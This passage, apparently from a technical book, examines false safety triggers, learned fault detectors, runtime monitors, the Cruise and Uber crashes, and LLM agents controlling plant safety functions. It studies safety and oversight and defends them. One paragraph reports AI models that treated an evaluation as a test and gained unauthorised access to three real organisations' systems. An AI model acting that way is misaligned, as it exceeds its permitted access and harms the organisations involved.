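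However, getting authorisation can use up much of the time available to reverse a wrong shutdown, as the paperwork at River Bend shows. A planned bypass can wait for a signature, but an operator whose core has lost cooling must be able to override a false trigger at once and record the reason afterwards. The override should apply to one valve and expire automatically, so that it doesn't become a lasting bypass.

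If crews regularly bypass the same trigger, the designer should change the logic. River Bend's procedure called for a jumper whenever the RHR system was cooling water at 200°F or below. The jumper would have been unnecessary if the logic had switched off the 135 psi trigger below that temperature and switched it back on above it. A false temperature reading could then leave the trigger off when it should be on, but the separate interlocks at 200 psi would still close the valves.

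## Using a learned model to recognise the trigger

A designer can write a rule that combines pressure with temperature, as River Bend's logic could have done. Writing a rule for a hundred readings is much harder, because nobody can list every combination that indicates a broken pipe. Engineers can instead train a model on labelled recordings of the plant in normal and faulty conditions. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. If the model's output can open or close a valve, the valve has a learned trigger.

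### What changes when the rule comes from data

The autoclosure interlock depends on one number, about 585 psi, which an engineer can look up and compare with the strength of the piping. A learned model may contain thousands or millions of numbers that together determine which readings will close the valve, but no document states which readings those are. An assessor has to find out by testing the model, and knows the result only for readings that someone has tested.

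Two kinds of model are common. A classifier picks one condition from a list, such as "normal", "pipe break" or "pump failure". An anomaly detector learns only what normal operation looks like and flags anything too different from it. A simple anomaly detector calculates

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is the list of their normal averages, and S is a table of how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. Suppose two readings usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D² is 4.2. If one is two above and the other two below, D² is 80. Separate limits on each reading would treat these cases alike, but a detector with a D² threshold of 9.2, which gives a false alarm on 1% of normal samples, would flag only the second.

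At Sequoyah, a pressure of 2,000 psi in water at 144°F would have been far outside the normal pattern. But an anomaly detector shows only that something is unusual. If the designer had connected its output to the suction valve, the valve would still have closed. The detector would have helped only if the designer had used it to block a closure based on a doubtful pressure reading.

Classifiers usually attach a confidence to each answer. The model gives every condition on its list a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

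confidence in condition i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(z) over all the conditions.

If a model gives three conditions scores of 4, 0 and 0, its confidence in the first is 96%. If the scores are proportional to the readings, a disturbance twice as large doubles the scores and raises the confidence to 99.9%, even though the training data may not have included a disturbance that large. The model also labels a fault that isn't on its list as one of the listed conditions, sometimes with high confidence.

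Real accidents are too rare to fill these gaps. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) uses operating records from a reactor with 33 normal runs and 11 scrams, or rapid shutdowns. If a model recognised all 11 scrams, its true miss rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 real events without a miss. Most researchers therefore use simulators, according to *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025), a study at a working research reactor. A simulator can produce 300 pipe breaks in an afternoon, but a model trained on them learns the simulator's assumptions as well as the physics.

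### Results on simulated plants

Three studies show what learned diagnosis can do and how its performance drops outside the conditions it was trained on. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) tests the distance formula on a simulated nuclear plant. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* (Stefenon and Yow, 2026) uses the same simulator to train a neural network that treats the plant's readings as a web of linked points. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) includes a test on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since 1993.

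| Study | Data | Conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohemeng and Sheldon | 96 readings, one sample every 10 seconds | Normal operation and 17 kinds of accident | Flags 96.61% of accident samples and 0.98% of normal ones |
| Stefenon and Yow | Readings from simulated reactor malfunctions | Normal operation, malfunctions and faulty sensors | Accuracy, precision and recall all above 96% |
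| *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters* | 34 readings, 17,289 samples | Healthy operation and 28 faults | 79% accuracy in operating modes outside the training data |

Ohemeng and Sheldon's detector flagged at least some samples from every kind of accident. It did worst on load rejection, in which the plant suddenly loses the demand for its electricity, flagging 70.6% of those samples. When they added a small drift of half a standard deviation to the sensor readings, the detector flagged 1.5% of the samples, hardly more than its false-alarm rate on normal data. They meant the drift to represent an attacker, but an ageing transmitter could drift by the same amount.

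Stefenon and Yow tested faulty sensors differently, by inserting readings from a simulated malfunction into normal data so that some readings no longer matched the rest. The model had to distinguish these sensor errors from real faults. The test resembles a transmitter suddenly reading high, as at Sequoyah, but Stefenon and Yow note that it is not meant to reproduce gradual drift or poor calibration.

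In the chemical plant, a classifier trained on other operating modes and used without adjustment had an accuracy between 67% and 89%, depending on the mode. One method of adapting it raised the average from 79% to 85%, but lowered accuracy in one mode from 88.5% to 85%. A reactor also has several operating modes, and a good average could hide a poor result in the mode where a wrong closure does the most harm, so an assessor should ask for the results in each mode.

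### From an error rate to false triggers a year

A false-alarm rate of 0.98% sounds low. But Ohemeng and Sheldon's data have a sample every 10 seconds, and a detector that ran all year at that pace would make about 3.15 million decisions. The expected number of false alarms is

3,153,600 × 0.0098 ≈ 31,000 a year,

or one every 17 minutes. The autoclosure interlock closed valves wrongly about 0.12 times a year at each plant.

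The total of 31,000 alarms depends only on the same rate holding all year. Counting each one as a separate false trigger also assumes that the alarms are independent. If they came in ten-minute runs of 60 samples each, there would be about 515 separate triggers a year.

Whether errors are independent matters much more if the designer requires several alarms in a row. With independent errors, three successive false alarms would occur only about three times a year, and the rule would delay recognition of a real trigger by 20 seconds. A drifting sensor would defeat this rule, as it defeats a time delay.

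The false-alarm rate of 0.98% is also uncertain. Ohemeng and Sheldon had 302 normal samples, which at 10-second intervals cover only 50 minutes of operation. They split the samples at random, so some test samples were probably taken within seconds of a training sample. With so few samples, the rate must be either one false alarm in 102 or two in about 204. If it was one in 102, the true rate could be from about 0.02% to 5%, even if the samples were independent.

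To match the interlock's 0.12 false triggers a year, the detector could be wrong on only about four samples in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 25 years of normal operation without a false trigger. Twenty-five similar plants could provide this by each running the detector for a year with its output disconnected from the valves. The trial would have to start again after any retraining.

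### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A designer can add out-of-distribution detection, a check for inputs unlike the training data. The check may use the distance formula or flag inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. It may also use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress readings and rebuild them. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar pattern.

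Ohemeng and Sheldon cite a test in which Aseeri withheld whole families of accidents from training and then checked whether several methods could recognise them as unknown. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Aseeri's own method, SCOPE, reached 0.884, and the distance formula 0.820. The distance formula had reached 0.9989 in Ohemeng and Sheldon's easier task of telling accidents from normal operation.

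If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.884 would catch only about 26% of unfamiliar cases when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of familiar ones. The distance formula would catch about 15% at the same false-alarm rate.

The check is harder in plants with several operating modes. Normal readings form a separate cluster for each mode, and a threshold wide enough to cover every cluster may also cover faults that lie between them. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) finds that gaps between clusters weaken methods based on distance, probability or confidence. A separate threshold for each mode would help, provided that the logic can determine which mode the plant is in.

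### Handing over to a simpler controller

The check is useful only if the system responds sensibly when it flags an input. In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the learned controller and switches control to a fallback if the learned controller appears unreliable. The fallback is a simpler controller or a preset action. The monitor may detect unfamiliar inputs or commands that would take the plant outside a fixed limit. It must switch while the fallback can still recover the plant. In the invented chemical reactor, the batch took 4.7 minutes to reach its decomposition temperature, so a fallback that needs three minutes to restore cooling must take over within 1.7 minutes.

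The monitor is itself a trigger and can make both kinds of error. If it flags familiar inputs, the plant loses a controller that was working well. If it misses unfamiliar ones, the learned controller keeps operating in conditions that its training did not cover. The designer must therefore choose the monitor's threshold and fail state as carefully as those of any other trigger.

The fallback state can also be wrong. For a learned trigger on an RHR suction valve, a fallback that closes the valve stops the cooling at every false alarm from the monitor, and one that leaves it open loses the automatic protection. Accidents are rare and so tend to look unfamiliar to the monitor, making it most likely to switch to the fallback when the plant needs a correct response. The designer should choose the fallback separately for each plant state, using the same kind of table as for the loss of power.

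Driverless cars are a practical example. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned on a collision involving one of its cars, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other from the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the cars monitored their own hardware and software and had five levels of response to a fault. At the mildest, the car finished its shift. At the others, it returned to base after the current trip, pulled over, steered to a safe place while slowing down on backup software, or stopped quickly in its lane.

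### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car was travelling at 19 mph and began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

After a collision, the car's software chose a response based on the type of object and which side of the car was hit. The car made an emergency stop after a severe collision, but after a milder one it pulled over into the outermost lane to get out of traffic. The software determined the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side. It therefore recorded a side impact and chose to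 pull over.

The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It had no need to move because it was already in the outermost lane, but it did not recognise this because of an error in its map.

The car stopped because a different monitor detected a growing difference between the wheels' rotation, caused by the pedestrian's body holding back one wheel. This put the car into a degraded state that called for an immediate stop, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her. No software had recognised that she was there by the time this second fallback ended the dragging that the first had caused.

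Learned and hand-written parts both contributed. Exponent says a deep-learning model predicted how people and vehicles would move, but redactions in the published report hide how much of the detection and tracking Cruise had also trained on data. A set table determined whether the car stopped or pulled over. The software had also lost its classification of the pedestrian, but this made no difference because the table treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. Cruise had no similar safeguard against a wrong position.

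The dragging would not have happened if a rule had kept the car still after it hit a possible person until someone had checked where that person was. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane, where another might run into it. That risk is smaller than the risk of driving over someone, and hazard lights and a call to a remote operator would reduce it. Exponent thought that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

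California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because regulators said the company hadn't told them about the dragging. Cruise recalled its cars that November to change how they respond after a crash. Koopman (2024), in a safety analysis based on the two reports, notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24%. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Both reports were written for a client with a stake in the findings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, observes that Quinn Emanuel's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not those at General Motors, which was also a Quinn Emanuel client. This criticism mainly concerns the account of who told regulators what. Exponent based its account of the car's movements on recorded data, although Cruise supplied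 it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber had dealt with false triggers by making its software wait. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

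The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
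| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

These were errors of recognition, the part of driving software that engineers usually train on data. Hand-written rules then turned them into a failure to brake. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle would follow its lane. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted her path then, steady braking at 2.7 metres per second squared (m/s²), well below its limit of 7 m/s², would have stopped the car in time.

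The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule stopped it from braking for one second. Uber had added this rule, called action suppression, because false alarms might cause needless violent manoeuvres. During that second, either the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator, and research that Exponent cites found that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Even an attentive operator could hardly have used that second unless she had already seen the pedestrian.

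Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the impact when the delay began. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Under that limit, immediate braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. Immediate braking at the full 7 m/s² would have cut it to about 18 mph. Another rule prevented hard braking if it could only make a collision less severe. An assessor who tested any of these rules alone could have missed their combined effect.

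Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of its advantage came from how it responded to the emergency.

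Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended an Uber test car, although the count doesn't show how many followed needless braking. Uber's mistake was to suppress braking without a working fallback. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

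### Where a learned trigger could help

A learned trigger's main advantage is that it can use many readings at once. Ohemeng and Sheldon compared the distance formula with separate limits on each reading, using the same data. The formula had an AUC of 0.9989, compared with 0.9932 for the separate limits, so its chance of ranking a normal sample above an accident was 0.11% rather than 0.68%.

*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* describes a test in which researchers falsified a reactor's neutron counts so that it appeared to have shut down suddenly. The control rods' positions and the recorded rate of change still showed steady high power. A rule that used only the neutron counts would accept the false shutdown, but a model that used all the signals could detect the conflict. In a harder version, the researchers also falsified the rate of change, so only the rod positions still conflicted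 with the false reading.

This is good evidence that combining signals can separate real conditions from false ones. Showing that the learned trigger reduces false trips would still require counting them at an operating plant, with the learned trigger in place or running beside the existing one.

Until there is such a count, a designer can limit what the model can do. One way is to keep the fixed rule but close a valve only if the model also classifies the reading as real. Suppose the model recognises 90% of false pressure readings at an RHR suction valve but wrongly blocks 5% of necessary closures. False closures would fall by 90%, and so would the core melts that NRC attributed to them. The interlock prevents so few accidents at power that losing 5% of its protection would hardly matter. A 5% loss would matter more for the isolation that stops a boiling-water reactor from draining, where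 it would raise the chance of failure from 3% to about 8%.

The model and the fixed rule should use different instruments where possible. Voting among copies of one model adds little protection because the copies tend to make the same errors, as with any shared software.

### What the functional-safety documents ask

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the main general document on this subject. It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. It covers three uses of AI:

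| Use of AI | Example for a cooling valve |
|---|---|
| Inside the safety function | A learned model decides when to close the valve |
| To control equipment that a conventional safety function guards | A learned controller adjusts the flow, and a fixed interlock stops it from cutting off the cooling |
| To help design the safety function | A model searches old recordings for a better threshold, which engineers then write as a fixed rule |

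A learned model is easiest to assess when it is used to help design the trigger, because the finished trigger has a written boundary. A fixed interlock around a learned controller is also easier to check than a learned trigger, but the interlock can still act wrongly, so it belongs on the list of commands.

ISO/IEC is developing a three-part series, TS 22440, with the same scope. It applies to all kinds of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and includes details on machine learning. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A draft at that stage can still change, so an assessor should check the status of each part before citing it in a safety case.

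Road vehicles have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to issue guidance before a full standard is ready. It covers errors in a vehicle's AI systems and adds to the existing standards for electronic faults and for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The Uber and Cruise crashes involved the second kind of hazard, as no hardware fault contributed to either.

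## Giving an AI agent authority over safety functions

A learned trigger recognises a condition, but a designer has already decided what happens next. An AI agent also chooses the action. Many of the agents that researchers are testing on industrial plants use a large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of text, with software that lets it read instruments and send commands. The argument that such an agent could wrongly cut off cooling, as the autoclosure interlock did, has four premises:

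1. The agent acts on a picture of the plant that it infers from readings, documents and messages.
2. That picture can be wrong.
3. Some of the commands it may give stop a safety function.
4. Nothing independent of the agent blocks or reverses such a command in time.

If all four are true, the agent can stop cooling that the plant needs even though no part has broken.

In STPA terms, the agent's picture of the plant is its process model. It contains far more than a relay's, including drawings and work orders. These can also be wrong, as the drawings at Summer were.

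*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant, and one of the simulated faults makes a pressure gauge read 1.2 bar too low. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, so the ordinary controller closes the vent to bring the reading back to 3.0 bar. This pushes the real pressure towards 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which a protective interlock acts. An agent that relied on the same gauge would make the same mistake.

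Agents can also misread their whole situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the AI developer's models were wrongly told that they had no internet access, then gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems, which they treated as part of a test. One model correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all.

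The commands an agent may give determine whether it can stop a safety function. In the simulated plant, the agent can change targets within fixed ranges, change the production rate and start standby pumps, but it can't set a valve directly. Limits on single commands don't rule out harmful combinations. At Davis-Besse, each of the two buttons had a proper use, but pressing both isolated both steam generators. Thirty permitted commands form 870 ordered pairs and 24,360 ordered triples, which is too many to review one by one. A designer therefore needs rules about plant states, such as "at least one steam generator must have feedwater".

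An agent can also stop a safety function through people. At Calvert Cliffs, technicians following a work order fed in the signal that closed the suction valve. Work orders written by an agent therefore belong on the list of commands, even if the agent has no connection to a valve.

A designer can do most about the last premise. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their plant 11 protective interlocks that the agent can't change or bypass. But each interlock only guards against a particular hazard. One that stops a heater at high temperature doesn't stop the agent from switching off a cooling pump. That would take a separate rule, for example that nobody may stop the last running pump while the core needs cooling. This rule also needs an exception, because a pump that is drawing in air may have to stop before it breaks.

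The argument is therefore sound for an agent that can stop cooling when no independent safeguard can prevent it. It doesn't apply to every agent in a plant, because the designer can make either of the last two premises false.

### Where an agent differs from an interlock

The comparison with an interlock leaves out an agent's ability to use context. The interlock at Sequoyah responded to one pressure reading. An agent could have compared that reading with the water's temperature, checked whether anyone was working on the instrument lines, and asked an operator before closing the valve. At Calvert Cliffs, an agent with no authority over the valve could have read the work order in advance and warned that the test signal was high enough to close the valve.

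The same flexibility lets an agent explain away a real alarm. Technicians often work on instruments during an outage, so "someone is testing the gauge" is usually plausible. If an agent had dismissed every high reading that triggered the RHR valve closures recorded through 1981, it would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed both real pressure rises. The simulated nuclear control room in *NRT-Bench* (2026) limits this danger with a list of 12 alarms that its LLM operators are not allowed to suppress.

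An agent is also harder to test than a relay. Developers usually build some randomness into an LLM's output, so the same readings can lead to different commands, and an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

Copies of one model can repeat an error at many plants, or within one plant if one copy checks another. In an invented example, if an agent gives a harmful command in one of 1,000 decisions and an independent check misses one in 100 of those commands, a harmful command gets through once in 100,000 decisions. If the checker is a copy of the agent and repeats its mistake in 30% of those cases, one gets through about once in 3,300 decisions. Any software shared by an agent and its checker reduces protection in the same way.

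### Experiments on simulated plants

The plant in *OperAItor* turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, then purifies the acetone by distillation. Conventional controllers run eight control loops. The agent works above them, diagnosing faults and proposing actions such as starting a standby pump. Vyas and Mercangöz tested four language models in 20 scenarios, each with up to three faults at once. They also compared five ways of checking a proposal: confirming only that the plant could carry out the command, having a second language model judge it, simulating the result, applying fixed rules about evidence and authority, and combining those rules with a forecast of the consequences.

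| Set-up | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, with a check | 5 to 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no check | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, checked by fixed rules | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, checked by an LLM | 15 |

Without an agent, the stops cost an assumed $399,000. The three models in the second row recovered 52% to 66% of that cost. In four scenarios the condenser had lost cooling, and no single action the researchers evaluated could have prevented a stop, so five stops is close to the best possible result with single actions. Fixed rules nearly halved the stops for Llama 3.2 3B. The LLM judge was associated with two more stops than no check. A difference of two scenarios in 20 could be chance, but the result gives no reason to trust one LLM to check another.

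Three features of the experiment made the agent's task easier than it would be in a real plant. The simulation paused while the agent decided. The simulated check used an exact copy of the plant's equations, which no real plant has. The interlocks also responded to the plant's true state rather than to gauges, so a faulty instrument could not trigger them falsely. The researchers measured success by stops and money, which suits this plant because its protective stops are safe. For example, when pressure in the distillation column gets too high, an interlock cuts the feed and the heat but opens the cooling water fully. The results therefore provide little evidence about a plant in which the protective action can itself remove cooling.

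Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, gave a small language model control of the rods in a simulated reactor. It had to choose one rod movement to bring the reactor to a requested power. With 1,000 training examples, it came within 1% of the target in 6% of runs. With 100,000 examples, it did so in 92%, and errors of more than 10% disappeared. If none occurred in 2,000 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. Lee and colleagues say they haven't covered sensor faults or abnormal operation, which matter most for a false trigger. The task also didn't include removing heat after shutdown.

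Other work also separates proposing actions from checking them. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) found that an LLM performed about as well as a conventional controller, and that returning rejected proposals to it for correction was critical. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), a simulation tests each action before the plant receives it. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) require an external check of every proposal. They include delay and integration with safety systems among the limits on using such agents.

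### Experiments on real equipment

Most of the evidence from real equipment comes from cooling systems run by reinforcement learning controllers, which learn by trial and error to improve a score, such as energy saved. These controllers adjust a fixed set of controls, so they have far less freedom than an LLM agent.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes trials from 2022 of an AI controller on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The controller could choose only from actions within set limits. It also predicted future sensor readings and rejected actions that might take them out of range, allowing for a safety margin. If no action passed, the building's existing controller took over. This protection depends on how accurate the predictions are, and two trials can't show how the system would handle rare faults.

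*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites energy savings of 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load in a tropical data centre, but describes production use as still early. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% in a production data centre. Energy savings show that a controller works well on ordinary days, but an assessor would also need to know how often it cut the cooling too far and how often the fallback took over.

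*Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California, has deployed a control system driven by a large language model. An accelerator is a safer place to try this than a reactor, because turning off the beam doesn't leave a core that needs cooling.

*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes giving an AI agent live control of data-centre cooling in stages. The agent first trains in a simulator with limits on its actions, then runs with real control hardware. In the next stage, "shadow mode", it receives live readings but its commands go only to a log. Engineers then give it control gradually. Shadow mode is a good way to count false triggers, but it can't show whether the agent would recover from its own mistake, because the logged commands never change the plant.

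There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent disabling residual heat removal at a real reactor. This is weak evidence of safety, because few if any agents have had the authority to do so. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators said that experience with AI in nuclear safety applications was limited.

### When advice becomes control

An agent that only advises leaves the decision to a person. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025), for example, uses LLM agents to support operators in a simplified simulation of nuclear emergencies. If the operator can check the advice before acting, this is safer than giving the agent control.

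Whether operators can check an agent's diagnosis depends on how much time they have. A crew with ten hours before the water boils can compare the diagnosis with separate instruments, but a crew with eight minutes may have to accept or ignore it without checking it. If crews nearly always accept it, the agent in effect controls the valve, and the operator's approval adds delay but little protection.

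Advice that takes effect slowly can also do harm. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) describes an AI system that has no control over the plant but recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then has more spurious trips, each of which shuts down the reactor and puts more demands on its safety systems.

### Stopping the agent as a fail state

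Operators must be able to stop an agent that is making mistakes. The table of fail states therefore needs an entry for "agent stopped", beside loss of power and loss of signal, that specifies what the equipment does next. The agent might stop because an operator presses a stop button, the network fails, the supplier withdraws the model, or the model refuses to continue when a command resembles something its developer trained it to avoid.

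In *OperAItor*, stopping the agent leaves the conventional controllers running on their last targets, and the interlocks keep working. If an agent moves the valves itself, nothing adjusts them once it stops. Leaving a valve at its last setting can be a good fail state for a few minutes but a bad one for an hour. For example, suppose the agent controls the cooling of the invented vessel, which gives off 500 kilowatts at 80°C, and stops while the cooling is removing only 450 kilowatts. If the cooling stays at that level, the liquid reaches 140°C in about 12 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes with no cooling. A real jacket would remove more heat as the liquid warmed, which would add time.

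Stopping halfway through a task can be more dangerous than never starting it. Suppose an agent switching from cooling pump A to pump B stops A first. If the agent fails or refuses to continue before starting B, neither pump runs. Starting B first avoids this, as long as the pipes can take the flow from both. When no order of steps is safe throughout, the agent should request the whole change from a conventional controller, which then completes or reverses it.

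A designer could arrange the handover to conventional control like this:

1. The conventional controller runs in the background at all times, with its own instruments and power supply.
2. The agent sends a regular signal. A simple switch transfers control if the signal stops, if a command goes outside fixed limits, or if an operator presses the stop button. The button cuts off the agent's commands but leaves the pumps running.
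3. The conventional controller starts from the valve's current position, to avoid a sudden movement.
4. A display shows the agent's last commands and any unfinished steps.
5. The agent gets control back only when an operator decides that it should.

The third step takes a small calculation. A common type of controller sets the valve to b + Ke + I, where b is the valve's normal position, e is the gap between the target and the reading, K is a fixed multiplier and I builds up over time to remove any lasting gap. If b is 60%, Ke is 4% and the valve is 70% open at the handover, the controller sets I to 6% so that the valve starts at 70% and moves smoothly from there.

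The handover also has a deadline, which was 1.7 minutes for the invented vessel. An LLM that needs 40 seconds for each proposal has time for two attempts. Vyas and Mercangöz removed this limit by stopping the plant's clock during decisions, so their results don't show whether the agents would have been fast enough.

Handing control to people is harder because operators who rarely run the equipment get out of practice, and some, like the crew at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, had never practiced with it. A plant whose fallback is manual control therefore has to schedule regular periods of manual operation.

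### Official guidance and law

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It says that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It associates LLMs mainly with business networks, and simpler predictive models with the levels closer to the equipment.

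In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved and providing a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. They advise owners to set the performance level below which that switch happens, add the AI's own failure states to their safety procedures, and compare how often it raises false alarms with how often the real condition occurs. They also advise owners to ask suppliers whether the system can work without a constant connection to the supplier's servers, since losing that connection can cause an unplanned stop.

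In their paper, the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. They are most concerned about AI whose failure could seriously affect safety and whose output people can't check in time. Such a system must either work properly or have more robust equipment around it that limits the harm. The regulators say that no method exists to quantify an AI component's chance of failure. A designer therefore has no figure to put into the calculations used for relays and valves. The regulators suggest using conventional systems to keep the AI's output within a safe range, and say that using AI would be very hard to justify in some applications. They also warn that identical AI systems at several reactors could fail from a common cause. The paper sets out principles and imposes no requirements.

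The US regulator, the NRC, had begun its own review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in June 2023. In October 2024 it found that the existing framework could generally accommodate AI but needed clarification in places. It lists eight possible gaps, including guidance based on the assumption that a person will act and test programmes that may leave out AI. Nuclear Engineering International explains another, in the rules that keep control rooms fit for people. If a plant ran without control room staff, those rules might need to focus on protecting equipment instead. A later project with French and German organisations is about using language software to analyse event reports, so it doesn't settle how much control an agent should have.

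The EU's binding AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems now start on 2 December 2027. They include human oversight, with a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Halting an agent that runs continuous cooling does not by itself keep the plant safe, so the designer also needs to provide a way to keep it safe after the agent stops.

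### How much authority to give

Supporters of wider AI control cite the limits of fixed controllers. Lee and colleagues argue that reactor control has barely changed since the 1970s, with engineers still tuning each plant by hand, and that small reactors in remote places will need to run with fewer staff. Vyas and Mercangöz describe faults that no designer wrote a rule for, which operators now have to solve under pressure. Opinion in the nuclear industry has also shifted. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writes that nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together three years earlier, but now even regulators embrace AI.

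Opponents object more to AI that can act without limits than to AI in the control room itself. *NuHF Claw* (2026) argues that giving an agent unconstrained authority violates defence in depth, the principle of using several independent layers of protection, and weakens the operator's final say. The three regulators add that the simplest suitable technology is usually best, because engineers can analyse how it fails.

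The two sides disagree less than it seems. Lee and colleagues describe their model as one component within a system of independent protection, and the agents in *OperAItor* can't override an interlock. The two sides disagree mainly about whether good results in simulation could ever justify relying on an agent without such protection. Nobody has yet shown how to turn those results into a failure rate for a real plant, so the case for keeping independent protection is much stronger.

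Within that layer's limits, a designer can give an agent different authority for different commands. Wrongly starting a standby cooling pump usually does little harm, so the agent might be allowed to do it alone. Closing a cooling valve should need separate evidence from a fixed rule or an operator. Starting a charging pump can overpressurise a cold reactor, so the designer can't set permissions only by whether a command starts or shuts off equipment. As for any other controller, the designer has to work from the list of commands and check each permission in every plant state.
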